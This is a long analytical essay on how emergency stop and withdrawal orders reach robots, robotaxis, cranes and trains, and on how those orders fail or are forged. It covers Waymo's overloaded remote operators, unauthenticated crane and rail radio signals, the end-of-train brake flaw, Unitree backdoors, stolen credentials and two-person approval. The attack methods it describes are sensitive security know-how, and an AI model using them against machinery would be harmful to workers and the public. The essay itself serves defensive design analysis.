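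These figures are invented. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors its ratio of remote operators to cars. In practice, the first case would need more than forty operators, because requests don't arrive evenly and a few busy minutes would create a queue.

If requests double and only 40 operators are on duty, half the fleet is stationary at any moment, often at an intersection. The operators can handle 80 requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer once every 10 minutes on average. Each car now needs help after every 5 minutes of driving, so it spends the other 5 standing still. The fleet would make 4,800 long stops an hour. Waymo's cars made 1,593 in 11 hours, so the real overload must have been far milder, at least on average.

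At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on operators in the Philippines during a local emergency, according to The Voice of San Francisco. But a power cut in San Francisco doesn't cut power to operators in the Philippines. Local knowledge may help with some questions, but too few operators would cause a queue wherever they worked.

An investigation by US Senator Ed Markey found that companies vary widely in their policies and in the qualifications they require of remote operators. A city dealing with several fleets therefore can't assume that one company's operators can do what another's can.

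Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the first responder hotline. This is a serious weakness because the hotline is busiest when the cars need the most help. Since July 2026, California has required an answer within 30 seconds. The surest way to meet that limit is to keep a separate team for officials' calls, with the power to stop or move cars, even if it has little to do on most days.

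Ordering the whole fleet to park can also reduce the operators' workload, because a parked car doesn't need advice about intersections. Waymo, quoted in Smart Cities Dive, said it told its cars to pull over and park so that they could return to their depots in waves. The order works best early, because once hundreds of cars are waiting in traffic, many may need an operator's help just to reach the kerb.

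### Cars with nowhere to go

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks, and the traffic afterwards trapped dozens of Waymo cars. Some of the cars ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Tow trucks had to get through the same traffic and took three to four hours to remove some of the cars, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

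None of these reports mentions an official ordering the cars out that night. An order would probably have achieved little once the roads were full. The manufacturer could have met its two-minute duty by sending a direction to cars that had no room to move.

Traffic was part of what held the cars in place, since city shuttle buses with human drivers got stuck too. But SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) relays an account of a disabled Waymo with a line of others waiting behind it. Human drivers gradually realised that the robotaxis weren't moving and overtook them one by one, so at least some of the robotaxis had a way round and did not take it.

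Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, described the same pattern in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). He said that if the first car in a line can't determine what to do, the rest become "paperweights". An operator who answers requests in the order they arrive may spend time on the fifth car while the first still blocks it. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed robotaxis blocking one another during the December outage and suggested that someone might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car separately.

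Lost connections may have made things worse in July. Many people in the area reported losing mobile service, and Koopman pointed out that a car without communications can't get help. He also put the number of remote assistants at a few dozen, too few if 100 cars got stuck at once. It isn't clear from the reports how many cars lost contact with Waymo.

The last resort is for someone at the scene to move the car by hand. Police and firefighters had to do this with Waymo cars in at least six incidents by March, according to a TechCrunch investigation cited in The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. But in his letter to the state after the fireworks, Lurie said that manual overrides for public safety staff reportedly "did not work as designed", as quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*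 (2026). He did not say in that passage whether the equipment failed or people couldn't get access to it.

Sometimes a driverless car cannot withdraw because the emergency crew is in its way. In its December letter, SFMTA described cars that came too close to an emergency scene and then reported that they could not move because responders or their equipment were too close. It is reasonable for a car not to drive near people on foot, but unless the responders can step back, a remote operator has to find the car another way out or someone has to take the controls.

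A car that can't leave could still move as close to the kerb as possible, save its battery and report what is blocking it. A company could also require a car to leave a crowded event before its charge falls below what it would need to sit in traffic for a few hours.

Keeping cars out from the start is easier than withdrawing them. For Fleet Week in October 2026, San Francisco planned to bar robotaxis from part of the northern waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m., Friday to Sunday, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. The city also had a geofence on 4 July, but the cars still got stuck. A closure can move the queue to its edge, and nobody can schedule one ahead of an earthquake.

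### Knowing that the robot has obeyed

The person who gave an order needs to know what happened to it. Even if a remote operator had already immobilized every driverless car nearby, the San Francisco firefighters who put up barriers at an overturned vehicle would still have needed them until someone told the crew that the cars had been immobilized.

When a robot doesn't reply to an order, the sender can't easily tell whether it obeyed, because either the order or the reply may have been lost. Suppose each has an independent 10 percent chance of being lost, and the robot obeys every order it receives. On average, 19 of every 100 orders would go unanswered, 10 because the order was lost and 9 because the robot obeyed but its reply was lost. After one unanswered order, the sender can do little better than guess whether the robot obeyed.

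Sending the order again is the obvious remedy, provided the robot won't repeat a movement it has already made.

A useful confirmation has to go beyond "message received".

| Report from the robot | What a fire captain can do |
|---|---|
| Order received | Stop resending it and wait |
| Unable to comply, route blocked | Clear the route or plan around the robot |
| Leaving now | Keep people off its route |
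| Arrived at the safe place | Use the area it has left |
| Motors off until released | Let her crew work next to it |

Spot's software can supply some of this information. Boston Dynamics recommends that programs sending commands that take longer to carry out keep the identification number the robot returns and use it to request progress reports. The robot also reports its position, any faults, whether its motors have power and which of its stops are active. A report that the motors are off is much better evidence that a stop order has been carried out than an acknowledgement of the order, because the motors could still be running when the robot acknowledges it.

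Confirmations from a robot need authentication as much as orders do. An attacker who can forge a "motors off" message can trick a crew into kneeling beside a robot that is about to move.

The confirmation also has to reach the right person. A remote operator may see that a car has stopped for good while the firefighter in front of it does not know. If she has to call separately about each of six cars, and each call takes 30 seconds to connect and lasts another minute, she spends nine minutes on the phone. One call about the whole group would be much quicker, provided one company runs all the cars and the operator can tell which ones she means. A signal on the outside of each car would be quicker still and would work without a network.

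When San Francisco police motorcycle officers escort dignitaries through the city, they signal to traffic with their voices, whistles and hands. SFMTA says driverless cars do not always recognize these signals or respond appropriately. The officers therefore block the cars by stopping their motorcycles directly in front of them, one officer to each car, even though standing still on a motorcade route is dangerous.

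## Stop commands sent by outsiders

Blocked signals and overworked operators can keep a genuine stop order from reaching a robot. Engineers who put cranes and trains under radio control decades ago worried about the same thing, and many of them made the stop command as easy to send as possible, so strangers can now send it too. Cranes and trains aren't robots in the sense used so far, but their owners have had much longer to learn what happens when outsiders can stop a machine.

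### Why designers left out the check

In August 1980, a freight train near Otłoczyn in Poland set off without permission toward an oncoming passenger train on the same line. The dispatchers knew the trains would meet but had no way to stop either one, and 67 people died. According to *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd* (2023), an article in the Polish rail magazine *Z Biegiem Szyn*, the decision to introduce *radio-stop* followed this collision. Radio-stop is a radio signal that makes trains apply their emergency brakes.

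An accident like that explains why nobody would want a dispatcher to have to enter a password before stopping a train. If the dispatchers at Otłoczyn had had a stop signal that required a code, and had mistyped the code, the trains would still have collided.

Designers also had reason to think that only people on site could send a command. Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications*, studied the handheld radio controls that workers use to drive cranes, hoists and mining machines. Manufacturers designed the radio protocols for safety decades ago, when the equipment needed to attack them was expensive. At that time, a command that reached a crane almost certainly came from a worker with a proper controller, so checking the sender would have added little. Programmable radios are now cheap, which makes false commands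 more likely, but the cranes still accept commands without checking who sent them.

Each controller sends its receiver a fixed pairing code, which resembles authentication and keeps cranes on the same site from responding to each other's operators. The code works well against accidental interference, but it doesn't stop someone who records and copies it, and some manufacturers print it on the case.

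### Industrial radio remote controllers

Andersson and colleagues, working for the security company Trend Micro, read the technical documents of 17 vendors and tested controllers from seven of them, which Trend Micro described as the most commonly deployed. They started with a toy crane in a laboratory, then tested real machines at construction sites, factories and transport businesses, and managed to move full-sized cranes. They found more than a dozen construction sites using such controllers within a 10-kilometre radius, and eight let them run tests.

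| Attack | What the attacker gains | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying a recorded command | Can repeat anything the operator has done | Worked on all seven controllers |
| Forging a command | Can order any movement, including the opposite of what the operator wants | Worked on two vendors' products, which they studied in detail |
| Repeating the emergency stop | Can keep the machine switched off | No vendor gave the stop message any special encoding |
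| Pairing a new controller | Takes over the machine, which then ignores its own operator | Possible with one vendor, if the customer had turned on an option |
| Reprogramming the controller | Can gain lasting control from anywhere | Possible through a compromised computer used to configure the controllers |

The missing protection was mostly ordinary, like the *rolling code* used by most car keys and garage-door openers. The code changes with every press, so replaying a recorded signal doesn't work. One industrial vendor included a changing code in its messages, but its receivers never checked it.

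The emergency stop on these machines is well designed at the receiving end. Two safety relays sit between the power source and all the other controls, so when they open, the machine loses power whatever the operator or a fault has switched on. But the radio message that opens them is as easy to copy as any other. An attacker who sends it repeatedly can keep a crane stopped indefinitely, even if the operator keeps resetting the stop. The owner may well mistake the attack for a broken part. The researchers suggest that criminals could use such attacks for extortion.

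In each of their field cases, Andersson and colleagues also switched the machine on after its operator had pressed the emergency stop. This is much more dangerous than a false stop, because a worker who has just stopped a crane may be walking under it. ISO's rule that only a deliberate reset may end an emergency stop is based on the assumption that the person resetting it has a legitimate reason to be there.

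Some controllers require the operator to enter a passcode or turn a key before starting the machine. The controller checks the passcode, but the start message it then sends contains no proof that anyone entered one. An impostor with his own transmitter can therefore send the start message without a passcode. To prevent this, the receiver has to do the check.

The vendors sent start and stop commands in the same way and left both unprotected. The fear of missing a genuine stop cannot explain this. It is a reason to accept a doubtful stop, but not a doubtful start, because a crane that ignores a start command just stays where it is.

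### Polish trains in August 2023

Late on 25 August 2023, someone near Szczecin, in north-western Poland, repeatedly transmitted the radio-stop signal, and railway radios also played the Russian national anthem. The signals delayed more than 20 connections, according to PKP PLK, the company that runs the national rail network (Notes from Poland, *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system*, 2023). More false signals followed elsewhere, bringing the weekend's total to nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed in at least four regions (Polskie Radio, *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland*, 2023).

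On Sunday 27 August, police in Białystok arrested two men, aged 24 and 29, whom prosecutors accused of sending the signal three times that morning. The older man was a police officer. Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023) reported that the force dismissed him and that a court approved three months' detention for both men. They faced up to eight years in prison.

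False signals continued after the arrests, halting another 25 trains in four regions on the following Tuesday, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023).

The Polish cybersecurity website Niebezpiecznik called the incidents pranks and pointed out that they required no hacking, because radio-stop has no encryption or authentication and its technical description is public. A deputy interior minister described the incidents as an attempt to destabilise the country before the October election. Stanisław Żaryn, the spokesman for the security services, said that Russia had an interest in destabilising Poland but that there was no information tying the incidents directly to Russian action.

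It is hard to establish who sent an unauthenticated stop signal, because a train receives the same signal from a bored teenager as from a foreign agent. In 2021, Poland's rail accident commission counted 706 uses of radio-stop and could not identify the sender in 460 of them. The rail regulator has also blamed thieves, who stop freight trains to steal fuel and gravel.

False signals were already routine before the August incidents, which attracted attention because of the anthem and the war in Ukraine. The regulator recorded between 482 and 709 unauthorised uses a year from 2018 to 2022, an average of about 1.5 a day.

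Poland's state audit office, NIK, found that between the start of 2012 and the middle of 2017 radio-stop prevented 58 accidents and PKP PLK recorded 1,873 unauthorised uses, or about 32 for every accident prevented. If the only alternative were no signal at all, keeping radio-stop would be right as long as an average false stop did less than 1/32 of the harm of an average accident, which is almost certainly the case.

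But the railway could also add a check to the signal. Suppose the check blocked every outsider and, by mistake, one genuine stop in 1,000. Over those five and a half years, it would have prevented 1,873 false stops and caused an expected 0.058 extra accidents. The check would be worth having if a false stop did more than about 1/32,000 of the harm of an accident. If an accident costs 10 million złoty, that is about 310 złoty per false stop, and delaying a full passenger train probably costs more.

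If the check were bad enough to block one genuine stop in ten, the break-even point would rise to about 31,000 złoty, and the open signal might well be the better choice. The failure rates and the cost of an accident are invented, and NIK's count of prevented accidents must involve some guesswork. Still, the designers' preference for an open signal makes sense only if the available checks are quite unreliable. That may have been true in the 1980s, but it is unlikely to be true of modern digital radios, at least after every train has one.

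### The link between the ends of American freight trains

American railways used to put a crewed wagon, the caboose, at the back of a freight train. An electronic end-of-train device has replaced it. This device reports its status by radio to a second device in the locomotive and can also receive a command to apply the brakes at the rear, which is useful on a very long train.

On 10 July 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published an advisory on a flaw in this link (CVE-2025-1727). CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) explains that the devices rely on a checksum. A checksum detects transmission errors, but anyone can compute a correct one, so it doesn't show who sent the message. An attacker could forge a brake command and make a train stop suddenly, or cause its brakes to fail. CISA rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10 on one version of the standard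 severity scale and 7.2 on a newer one.

All versions of the protocol have the flaw. Wabtec, Siemens and DPS Electronics have confirmed that their devices are affected. CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting it.

Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits, found the flaw in 2012. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* gives the following history, largely from Smith's account. Smith and a predecessor of CISA spent several years trying to get the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry body that maintains the protocol, to fix it. According to Smith, the AAR wanted proof from a real railway and would not accept laboratory results. In 2016 the *Boston Review* published an article based on his findings, and the AAR called it inaccurate. Eric Reuter, the other researcher, found the same flaw in 2018 and presented it at DEF CON, a hacking conference.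 Smith later learned that somebody had already reported it to the AAR in 2005. He submitted it again in 2024, and the advisory followed.

The AAR's request for a real-world test was partly reasonable, because a laboratory can't easily show how far away an attacker could be or what a forged command would do to a loaded train a mile long. But researchers can show that a receiver doesn't check who is sending without using a moving train. No responsible researcher could have carried out the test the AAR wanted without the AAR's help.

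Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, argued more persuasively to SecurityWeek that widespread attacks are unlikely without many people spread across the country, because an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, deep knowledge of the protocol and specialised equipment. Smith disputes the difficulty, saying that an attacker could take control of the brakes "from a very long distance away" with equipment costing less than $500, and could even shut down the national railway.

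The record so far supports Butera's view of how often attacks are likely. Polish railways get hundreds of false stops a year from a signal that almost anyone can send, while CISA knows of no attack on the American link. The American link is harder to attack, which seems to keep pranksters away. That difficulty would be much less of an obstacle to a determined attacker who wanted to stop or derail one particular train, since railways run for long distances through open country and two researchers worked out the protocol independently. Butera's argument is about widespread exploitation and doesn't rule out a targeted attack.

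### When the stop itself is dangerous

PKP PLK maintained throughout August 2023 that passengers were not in danger. This fits what happened around Białystok, where one false signal stopped five trains for a few minutes, according to Radio Kielce's *Policja zatrzymała dwóch mężczyzn*.

Poland's internal security agency (ABW) treated a later case as more serious. On 3 April 2025, officers in Wrocław arrested a 57-year-old man who, according to ABW (2025), had been using radio-stop for more than a year to halt trains on the city's bridges. The agency said he had created a risk of a large-scale transport disaster. It did not explain how, but one possibility is that passengers get tired of waiting and climb down onto a bridge with no footpath.

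PKP PLK and the security agency could both be right. A stop command that arrives at random usually catches a train somewhere harmless, but an attacker can wait until the train is somewhere more dangerous to stop. Designers who judge a false stop by its average effect, as in the calculation for Poland, will therefore underestimate the harm an attacker can do by choosing the place.

The American flaw is more serious because a forged message can make the brakes fail as well as stop the train. Smith believes brake failure could cause a derailment.

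| System | What the receiver did not check | What a false stop does | What else an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane controllers | Whether a command came from the operator's own controller and was new | Halts work, for as long as the attacker repeats it | Start and move the machine |
| Polish radio-stop | Who sent the signal and whether they were entitled to | Delays trains, sometimes in bad places | Nothing more with this signal |
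| American end-of-train link | Who sent the brake command | May stop a train suddenly | Possibly cause brake failure |

Radio-stop is the easiest of the three to abuse but does the least damage, because the signal can only stop a train, and a stopped train is usually safe. The crane vendors put all commands on one unprotected channel. A designer who wants a robot to accept stops from anyone nearby could follow the radio-stop principle by using an open channel only for stop commands and a separate, authenticated channel for starting and moving.

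Even a stop-only channel suits only some robots. A wheeled robot on a warehouse floor would be a good candidate. A command that anyone can send should at most make a drone hover or land.

Authentication would not prevent jamming, which can halt any crane that stops when it loses its controller's signal. Trains with radio-stop don't depend on a continuous signal, so jamming wouldn't stop them, but it could block a real alarm.

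### Why replacement took years

By 2019, some of the crane-control vendors had issued software updates. According to Trend Micro's *Attacks Against Industrial Radio Remote Controllers*, some vendors were also building on open standards such as Bluetooth Low Energy instead of their own radio protocols.

The receiver is usually on top of the machine, so to install an update a technician has to climb up, open the housing and attach a cable. One of the 17 vendors said it had 410,000 systems installed. If a quarter of those needed an update and each took two hours, the job would occupy about 114 technicians for a year of 1,800 working hours. An industry can manage that, but individual owners have little reason to update a crane that still works. At one factory the researchers visited, an overhead crane from 1997 had received a radio controller in 2012 that nobody had touched since. Vendors also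 stop supporting some systems that are still in use, so no updates are available for them.

Owners can meanwhile choose controllers with a "virtual fence", often an infrared beam, which makes the machine ignore commands unless the controller is nearby. This partly restores the old assumption that whoever sends a command is on site, but an attacker who learns what the beam transmits could imitate it. Some vendors use a radio heartbeat for the same purpose, and the researchers forged one.

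The delay on the Polish railways had more to do with the size of the network. NIK's 2018 report found that PKP PLK had mainly recorded false signals and tried to trace the senders, with little success. Arrests are a poor substitute for authentication when so many people can send the signal, and in the Wrocław case it took several agencies more than a year to catch one man.

The lasting remedy is GSM-R, a digital radio system for railways. PKP PLK brought it fully into service on its first sections, around Warsaw and Gdańsk, on 14 December 2025. PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) announced an extension to about 1,500 kilometres of line, with full operation planned from 8 March 2026. The extension is roughly a tenth of the programme, which Railway PRO's *Poland completes installation of GSM-R on the Central Railway Line* puts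 at about 14,000 kilometres and more than 3 billion złoty. PKP PLK planned to begin testing on the main line south from Warsaw in August 2026.

PKP PLK says the new radio greatly reduces the risk of unauthorised alarms, while CUPT, a Polish body that handles European Union transport funds, says modern safeguards in the new train-control system prevent it. PKP PLK's wording is safer, because the unauthenticated emergency messages that de Ruiter and colleagues found in European train control travel over this kind of network. An outsider would still have to get past the network's own protection first, which is far harder than buying a walkie-talkie.

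In the United States, the flaw is hard to fix because it is in a shared standard. Siemens says that no software fix is currently planned and that it can't offer countermeasures for its own products. If one manufacturer added authentication by itself, its devices would probably no longer work with everyone else's, and railways need the devices at the front and back of a train to communicate. The AAR is therefore pursuing new equipment and a new protocol. SecurityWeek reported that railways would have to upgrade about 25,000 devices in locomotives and 45,000 at the ends of trains, and that they expected to begin in 2026, 21 years after the flaw was first reported.

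Until the new devices arrive, operators have little guidance. CISA generally advises keeping control systems off the internet and behind firewalls, which is sensible for most industrial equipment but wouldn't stop someone with a radio beside the track.

The changeover also brings back the risk of missed alarms that led designers to leave out the check. A train with only the old radio can't receive an alarm sent on the new one, so some trains will miss genuine stops if a railway switches off the old signal too early. The failure rate could then be closer to one in ten than one in 1,000. If the railway keeps the old signal as a backup, outsiders can keep using it to stop trains until the last old radio is gone. Fitting trains with both radios before changing the line reduces the problem, but the railway then has to pay for two systems for several years.

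## Valid credentials in the wrong hands

Adding authentication to a railway's stop signal keeps out a prankster with a walkie-talkie, but not a malicious dispatcher or a thief who has the dispatcher's password. A digital signature shows that someone used a particular private key. The robot can't determine whether the key's owner was the one using it, or whether someone was threatening, bribing or deceiving her.

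In February 2010, more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars wouldn't start or that the horns were sounding out of control. The dealership that sold them the cars had fitted a remote-control device for use against customers who fell behind on payments. According to Carlton (2010), in *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*, police arrested a 20-year-old former employee, who they said had logged in with a former colleague's password. *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier on Security, 2010) reports that the dealership had closed his own account when it let him go, which is standard security practice.

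The intruder allegedly searched for particular customers by name at first, then found a list of all 1,100 customers with the device and worked down it alphabetically. The trouble first looked like a system failure, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010), and it ended only when the dealership reset its passwords. The device acted on the starter, so it presumably couldn't stop a moving car; if it could have, the intruder might have killed someone.

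Insiders may not even need a colleague's password. If Polish police had held credentials for radio-stop, the officer accused of stopping trains around Białystok would probably have had his own.

### A false withdrawal order during a fire

Suppose a pump hall at a chemical plant is on fire. Robot 18 is beside a trapped worker, giving him light and a radio link to the crew. Robot 17 is measuring gas so the crew can reach him, and two wheeled robots are patrolling a storehouse on the other side of the site. A man with a fire captain's stolen tablet orders all four robots to go to the west yard for an hour, saying a tank may explode.

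The order is new and unaltered, it names the right robots and the right area, and the captain's certificate entitles her to order withdrawals, so all four robots leave. Each reports that it has arrived at the safe place. The plant's operator sees nothing odd, because the fire is real and a captain would clear the site before an explosion. If the thief had jammed the radio instead, the operator would have seen the links drop and looked for a cause.

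The false order may also do harm through people. If the crew believes the warning about the tank, it may pull back too.

Say robot 18 takes three minutes to walk out, and the real captain discovers the order *D* minutes after it was sent and immediately sends the robot back. If the route is still open, the worker is without it for

*D* + min(*D*, 3) minutes.

If she notices after one minute, he is without it for two minutes, and if she notices after ten, he is without it for thirteen. A false order that sends the patrol robots away from the storehouse may give thieves all the time they need, even if everybody recognises it as false a quarter of an hour later.

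### Emergency requests from hacked government accounts

The scenario is invented, but criminals already exploit urgent official requests in another field. In an *emergency data request*, an official asks a company to hand over customer information immediately, without the usual review. The FBI warned in *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) that criminals were probably breaking into American and foreign government email accounts and using them to send false requests.

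The warning is about criminals seeking personal data, so it applies to robots only by analogy. A company that receives an emergency geofencing message by e-mail is in much the same position, with an urgent demand from an official's real account and little time to think about it.

The FBI quotes advertisements from criminal forums. One seller offered government e-mail addresses, guidance on making the requests and stolen subpoena documents to go with them. Another claimed to have accounts from more than 25 countries, and a third offered lessons for $100. Because sellers exaggerate, these claims are weak evidence of how many accounts criminals control, but they are better evidence that a market exists, which Krebs on Security (2024) also describes.

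Some of the false requests included a claim that someone would suffer greatly or die unless the company answered immediately. The FBI notes that criminals use urgency to make reviewers skip their checks. A withdrawal order is easier to fake because everyone expects such an order to be urgent.

A careful reviewer can catch a false data request, as PayPal did when it refused one that included a case number and a legal code. But someone reviewing a data request can take longer than the two minutes California allows for directing a fleet. The FBI advises companies that suspect a request is false to contact both the sender and the authority it supposedly comes from. Contacting the authority is more useful, because a reply to a hacked account goes to the hacker.

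Enrolling officials in advance doesn't solve this problem by itself. The company can confirm with the fire department that the captain works there, but if it then e-mails her a password for geofencing messages, anyone reading her e-mail gets the password too.

The FBI also recommends switching on administrators' powers only when they need them. A fire department could likewise activate a captain's power to order robots away only for a shift or an incident. A tablet stolen from an off-duty captain then couldn't be used to order robots away until her next shift. But an off-duty captain who came across a crash would have to ask a dispatcher.

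### The manufacturer's way in

Many robots connect to their manufacturer for updates and diagnostics. Anyone who controls that connection may be able to command the robot without stealing anything from the fire department or the owner.

In March 2025, the security research group AHA! disclosed an undocumented remote-access service on the Go1, a four-legged robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the manufacturer and anyone else with the right key could use the service to take complete control of the robot. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, the researchers who found the flaw, confirmed it on each other's robots, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Makris told Axios he couldn't say whether Unitree had meant to build a surveillance tool or had designed the system carelessly.

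The intention matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to buy the robots, but less to the question of who can give them orders, because an owner who didn't know about the service couldn't turn it off, whatever the intention was.

Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the management key of an outside cloud service, which it had since shut down. In its statement, printed by TechBullion, Unitree said that the cloud company had supplied, stored and checked the key, and that the loss had nothing to do with Unitree's security management. Unitree may be right about who lost the key, but it chose the service, and the robots' owners had no say in that choice.

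Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* reports that production of the Go1 had ended two years earlier, and Unitree says its later robots don't use that service. But in September 2025, researchers disclosed a separate wireless flaw in four newer models. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* says that one compromised robot could take over others within radio range. Unitree announced on 29 September that it had fixed most of the problems.

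How far such a compromise spreads depends partly on how the manufacturer assigns keys. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, contrasts Spot, which has separate keys for each robot, with Unitree machines that have had weaknesses in credentials shared across the fleet. Sabouri relied on public documents, so the comparison may miss protections the companies haven't disclosed. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, also found fixed keys in a humanoid robot's encryption system; a stolen fixed key keeps working even after the theft is discovered.

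In August 2026, security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed that Unitree's cloud service would give a G1 humanoid robot's secret key to any logged-in customer. The service authenticated the customer correctly but had no authorization check to confirm that the customer owned the robot. Unitree had added one in July, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*.

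Other flaws let an attacker within Bluetooth range take control of the robot. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* notes that Laflamme tested the spread from robot to robot on only two machines in one room, and that he praised Unitree's response. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* reported no confirmed software fix for the robot itself when he published. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) says that Unitree released an update on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, but that Laflamme had not checked it.

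The same article describes a flaw in Shark's robot vacuum cleaners that is closer to the problem with officials' certificates. Each vacuum had a genuine certificate for connecting to a cloud service, but its permissions were so broad that anyone who took the certificate from one vacuum could use it to command others in the same region. SharkNinja fixed this on its own servers in July 2026. If a captain's certificate let her withdraw any robot in the state, anyone who stole her tablet could likewise withdraw them all.

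An owner can ask the manufacturer to connect only after someone on site approves. Cutting the connection altogether protects better against intruders but also stops updates. Neither option works for robotaxis, because the company that runs them has to be able to command them. A sensible company would at least prevent a single employee from sending an order to the whole fleet.

### Requiring more than one officer

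Suppose three officers can approve a withdrawal. Each has a 1 percent chance of having a compromised account and a 10 percent chance of being unreachable when a real order is needed. These figures are invented, and the chances are assumed to be independent.

If one approval is enough, an attacker can issue a false order whenever at least one account is compromised, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99³. A genuine order fails only if all three officers are unreachable, with probability 0.1³. If two approvals are necessary, the corresponding probabilities are

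3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ and 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³.

If all three must approve, they are 0.01³ and 1 − 0.9³.

| Approvals required | Exposure to a false order | Failure to issue a true one |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 2.97% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 27.1% |

Requiring all three to agree looks like a bad idea for almost any emergency. Requiring two of the three looks good, and it is better on both counts than relying on one named officer, for whom the figures would be 1 percent and 10 percent. A plant where only the fire-safety manager can order robots out could therefore reduce both risks by naming two more people and requiring any two to agree, although reaching the second person would take time.

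The advantage of requiring two of three approvals rather than one is less obvious. Suppose the site needs four genuine withdrawals a year, the 1 percent is an annual figure, and an attacker who can send a false order sends one that year. Requiring the second approval then prevents about 0.029 false orders a year and blocks 0.108 genuine ones. This is worthwhile only if a false order does at least 3.7 times as much harm as a blocked genuine one. That could be true if a false order would pull robots away from a trapped worker, but probably not if it would only send a robotaxi round the block.

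A shared login removes the protection of requiring two approvals. If the three officers all use the duty desk's account, and each is as likely as before to leak the password, one leak lets an attacker enter both approvals. The exposure goes back up to 2.97 percent, about 100 times what it would be with separate logins. Officers who follow the rule still have to wait for a second person, so genuine orders still fail 2.8 percent of the time.

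Separate logins may also have a common weakness. If one administrator can reset all three passwords and has a 0.5 percent chance of being compromised, the exposure can't fall below 0.5 percent however many officers must approve. A shared network can also make all the officers unreachable at once. If there is a 5 percent chance of this, the failure rate when two of three must approve rises from 2.8 to about 7.7 percent.

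Criminals can also coerce the people who hold the credentials. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history of the practice, opens with two robberies that defeated it. In 1983, robbers at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport threatened the two guards who each knew part of the vault combination. An insider had told them which guards to threaten. In Belfast in 2004, a gang held hostage the families of two Northern Bank officials who both had vault keys, and the officials let the robbers in. Few people would go to such lengths to move an inspection robot, but they might to move a robot guarding £26 million in gold.

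Two-person approval is more useful against an honest mistake. On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency started a missile drill by playing a recording to three officers. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise" but also included the sentence "this is not a drill". *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) describes how one officer, who later reported hearing only that sentence, sent a real missile alert to the whole state. The officer had a valid login, and the software asked only whether the officer wanted to send the alert.

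Other officers in the room knew it was an exercise. If the software had required one of them to approve the alert, which would have taken seconds, the alert would almost certainly never have gone out. The agency now requires two officers with credentials to sign in and approve every alert and test.

In earlier guidance, reproduced by the security company Tenable, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said organisations do not require two-person approval when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. In the current version, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization*, NIST only asks them to consider the risk of requiring it in such cases, and suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people can't easily conspire. The newer wording seems better, because Hawaii's false alert was itself a threat to public safety.

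A second approval makes most sense for restarting a robot near people and for withdrawing one that somebody depends on, provided the second officer is in the same room or on the same radio channel.

### Limits on a single order

A site can also limit what one compromised account can do. Most of these limits add little delay to an ordinary genuine order.

| Limit | What it stops | Delay to a genuine order |
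|---|---|---|
| Small maximum area | One order emptying a whole site or city | None, unless the emergency is large |
| Automatic expiry | A forgotten false order staying in force | None at first, but someone must renew a long withdrawal |
| Notice to a second party | A false order passing unnoticed | None, if the robot doesn't wait for a reply |
| Rate limit | A long run of false orders | None until the account reaches the limit |
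| Cancellation by another officer | A false order continuing after someone spots it | None, unless someone cancels a genuine order |
| Tamper-evident log | An insider hiding what he did | Practically none |

Limits on area and rate work best together. A circle with a radius of 300 metres covers less than a thousandth of a city 20 kilometres across, so an attacker would need over 1,100 such closures to shut the whole city to robotaxis. If each account could order only five an hour without a second officer's approval, that would take more than nine days. In Austin, disabling 100 cars would have taken 20 days under a limit of five a day, and the dealership would surely have noticed sooner.

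Neither limit stops someone who wants a particular robot out of a particular room. Both can hinder the response to a large wildfire, when a dispatcher may need to close half a county. Reaching a limit should therefore prompt a request for a second approval, not a refusal. Each account should have its own limits. Otherwise, an attacker could use up a shared allowance and leave none for the real captain.

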